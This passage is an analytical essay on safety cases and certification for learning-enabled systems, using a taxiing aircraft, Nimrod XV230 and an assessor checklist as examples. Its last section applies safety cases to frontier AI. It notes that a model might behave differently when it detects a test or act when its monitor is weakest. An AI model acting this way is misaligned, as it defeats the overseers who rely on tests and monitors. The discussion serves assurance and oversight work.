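The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change. It recommends working incrementally and using experience from lower-risk applications. As a roadmap, it gives developers no new way to obtain approval.

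The table compares the main texts. Its entries on generated arguments are interpretations, because none of the texts was written with argument generators in mind.

| Text | Argument required? | Formal or generated argument? | Change to the model or operating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, a safety case | Probably acceptable if reviewers can follow it | Authority reviews changes to the approved type; manufacturer monitors service |
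| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes in substance, as a safety concept | Probably acceptable on the same condition | Authority reviews changes to the approved type; manufacturer reports from service |
| UL 4600 | Yes, a safety case | Acceptable if the tools are trustworthy enough | Developer reviews and updates the case |
| DO-178C | No, evidence for set objectives | Formal proof can support some objectives | Developer analyses the change and repeats affected work |
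| EASA's proposal | Objectives for AI assurance, not a free-form safety case | Formal methods may provide evidence | A retrained model needs new evidence |
| FAA roadmap | Sets no requirement | Sets no requirement | Treats fixed and continually learning systems separately |

### When an authority may rely on a tool

DO-178C's rule for development tools is useful for judging how much checking an argument generator saves. Under that rule, a tool needs qualification, which means evidence that it does its job correctly, if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, requires the most evidence for a tool that could insert an error into the most critical airborne software, and the least for one that could only fail to detect an error.

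The same rule would work well for assurance-case tools. If a reviewer reads all 300 generated goals and checks them against the design model, the generator needs no qualification, because the review should catch its mistakes. If the reviewer reads the pattern and only 20 of the goals, the generator has replaced most of the review, so its developer should show that it fills in patterns correctly.

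A tool that checks the argument needs similar evidence if people stop looking for the mistakes it should find. Language models are poor candidates for qualification as argument writers because nobody can specify in advance which inputs they will handle correctly. People therefore still have to check everything the models write.

Software that evaluates a claim during taxiing and can stop the aircraft is part of the aircraft's own software rather than a development tool. It needs approval as such, even if engineers call it part of the safety case.

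### Permission that changes with the evidence

A single approval does not suit a self-driving vehicle well because, as Wagner and Carlan point out, its safety case can become invalid over time. Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu propose dynamic certification, in which regulators approve combinations of use and context and revise the list as they learn more. For the taxiing aircraft, regulators might first approve taxiing at 10 knots on a dry runway in daylight. They would need further evidence to approve taxiing at 25 knots at dusk.

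Aviation already has a precedent in its rules for twin-engine airliners, which once had to stay within an hour's flight of a suitable airport. The FAA let approved aircraft fly up to two hours away from 1985, and up to three from 1988. Approval depended partly on how rarely their engines shut down in service, with targets of about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for the two-hour limit and about 0.02 for the three-hour limit. Airlines could collect much of this evidence on routes near airports, where a shutdown was much less dangerous.

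The main objection to dynamic certification, and a serious one, is that regulators would be testing on the public. After 3,000 taxi operations without a violation of the 2 m limit, engineers can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 27,000 more operations without a violation. If the true rate were just under one in 1,000, there would be about 27 violations during those additional operations.

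The regulator can limit the harm by suspending permission after the first violation, but this strict rule would also delay many good systems. An aircraft with a true rate of one violation in 10,000 operations would have only a 7% chance of completing the 27,000 operations without one. Even an aircraft ten times better would be suspended about a quarter of the time.

Supporters of dynamic certification can fairly reply that a fixed approval also exposes the public to uncertainty, because rare faults appear in service under any system of certification. Dynamic certification at least requires the regulator to decide in advance what would lead it to narrow the permission. Regulators already narrow permissions after accidents, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars in October 2023 after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian.

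This reply works only if the evidence for each extension comes mainly from conditions where a mistake does little harm. At dusk, for example, a pilot could steer while the network made its estimates in the background. Engineers could then measure the network's errors without letting those errors affect the steering. Supervised trials would still have to follow, to show how the aircraft behaves when one bad estimate changes its position and therefore the next image.

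Consent is a separate difficulty because pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot opt out of the risk from a driverless car. A confidence calculation cannot justify that risk on their behalf. Elected authorities have to decide which risks the public may face, publish the limits and give the affected people a way to object.

### What went wrong with Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a recent safety case, which should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot duct.

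Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, had presented the case as complete while about 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% unclassified. Neither the customer nor the independent adviser had stopped the case from going through. Haddon-Cave wanted future cases to be short, easy to understand and written by people close to the aircraft.

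Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Someone asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and interpret doubtful evidence favourably. She recommended looking instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

A company that writes a case mainly to satisfy a regulator also has a financial reason to be selective about evidence. NCC Group's *Goal-based regulation* gives the example of companies that advertise how far their cars travel between human interventions. The figure depends on where a company tests and which interventions it counts. A company can choose the most flattering figure to support a broad goal such as "safer than a human driver" unless the case divides the goal into specific claims.

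It is also uncertain whether safety cases reduce accidents. Britain introduced them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Other reforms followed, including a new regulator, so a later fall in accidents would not show how much the safety cases contributed. A stronger study would introduce safety cases at different times for comparable operators and compare their incident rates, but few industries have enough similar operators, or enough serious accidents, to make this easy.

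Newer kinds of case would help with some of these problems and could make others worse.

| Problem | Formal argument | Generated argument | Updated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | A checker can search for counterexamples, but only within the chosen model | The pattern asks the same questions of every hazard, including inconvenient ones | Failures in service can contradict the authors |
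| Writing for the regulator | Hidden premises are harder to leave out; unfamiliar notation can discourage questions | A company can produce an impressive volume of argument cheaply | Fixed thresholds make results harder to reinterpret |
| Unfinished work, as with Nimrod | A simple check finds open goals | The generator can list missing evidence automatically | Old open items stay visible if nobody can close them without a reason |
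| Thin evidence of benefit | A valid proof does not show fewer accidents | Faster production does not show fewer accidents | Forecasts and outcomes from a whole fleet allow a comparison |

A formal check would probably have exposed Nimrod's open hazards, but the people involved already had access to the hazard log. They also needed someone with enough authority and independence to refuse approval. A tool will make little difference if a company can close its warnings as casually as it could ignore them on paper.

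### A checklist for an assessor

The following checks use the taxiing aircraft as the example but apply to any learning-enabled system. The case should go back to its authors if any answer is unsatisfactory, even if the calculated confidence is high.

1. Write down how somebody could measure the top claim. For the 2 m limit, this includes the point on the aircraft, the duration and the operating conditions.
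2. Ask people who did not write the case to list the causes of failure before they see the authors' list. Investigate every cause that appears only on their list.
3. Choose the most important steps in the argument and try to describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
4. Match every test report to the exact network, training data and hardware on the aircraft.
5. Recalculate any claimed failure rate. Check whether the trials were independent and whether they contained realistic proportions of wet evenings and worn markings.
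6. Trace each barrier back to its sensors, power supply and software. Look for anything it shares with the component it is meant to protect against.
7. Read every open goal and unresolved doubt, and find the person who accepted the remaining risk.
8. List the tools whose output nobody checks. Ask for evidence that each one works, including a test with a planted fault.
9. Confirm that someone receives the monitoring results, knows the thresholds and has the power to stop operation without waiting for commercial approval.
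10. Agree in writing which changes the operator may make alone and which require the authority's permission. Retraining the network belongs in the second group.

The assessor should also record what would have led them to refuse certification. If they can't think of anything, the review has probably become a formality.

### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers and government researchers have begun to apply safety cases to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen described four types of argument for use in these safety cases. A developer might argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it could cause one. For very capable systems, a developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

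Some assurance-case practices apply to language models as well as aircraft. A written case can expose assumptions about who will use the model, which tools it can access and what its monitors will detect. Reviewers can challenge those assumptions with defeaters, and a developer can specify in advance which test result would end a deployment.

Inability arguments are weaker than they may look. When testers fail to make a model do something dangerous, they show only that they could not do it with the methods they used. Users may find better prompts, connect new tools or train the model further. An engineer can often physically limit an aircraft's speed, but even the developer of a general-purpose model may not know its limits.

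Control arguments resemble the guard around the taxiing network, but the statistics do not transfer directly. For the taxiing network, provoked errors can represent errors in service partly because an image does not change in response to the guard. A capable model, however, might behave differently when it detects a test, or act when the monitor is weakest, and a malicious user can keep trying until an attack works. Testers therefore have to search for the attacks most likely to succeed, and the case should make a claim about that search instead of presenting the attacks' success rate as the failure rate in service.

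Arguments that rely on another AI system's approval can also become circular, because models with similar training may share the fault that the approval should rule out. The developer needs evidence about the reviewing model that does not come from the model under review or from models with similar training.

The methods transfer best to a specific deployment. A model deployed with known users, limited tools and a monitor that can switch it off has something like an operational design domain. A developer who releases the weights for anyone to download loses control of all three, and cannot recall the model if an assumption in the case turns out to be false.
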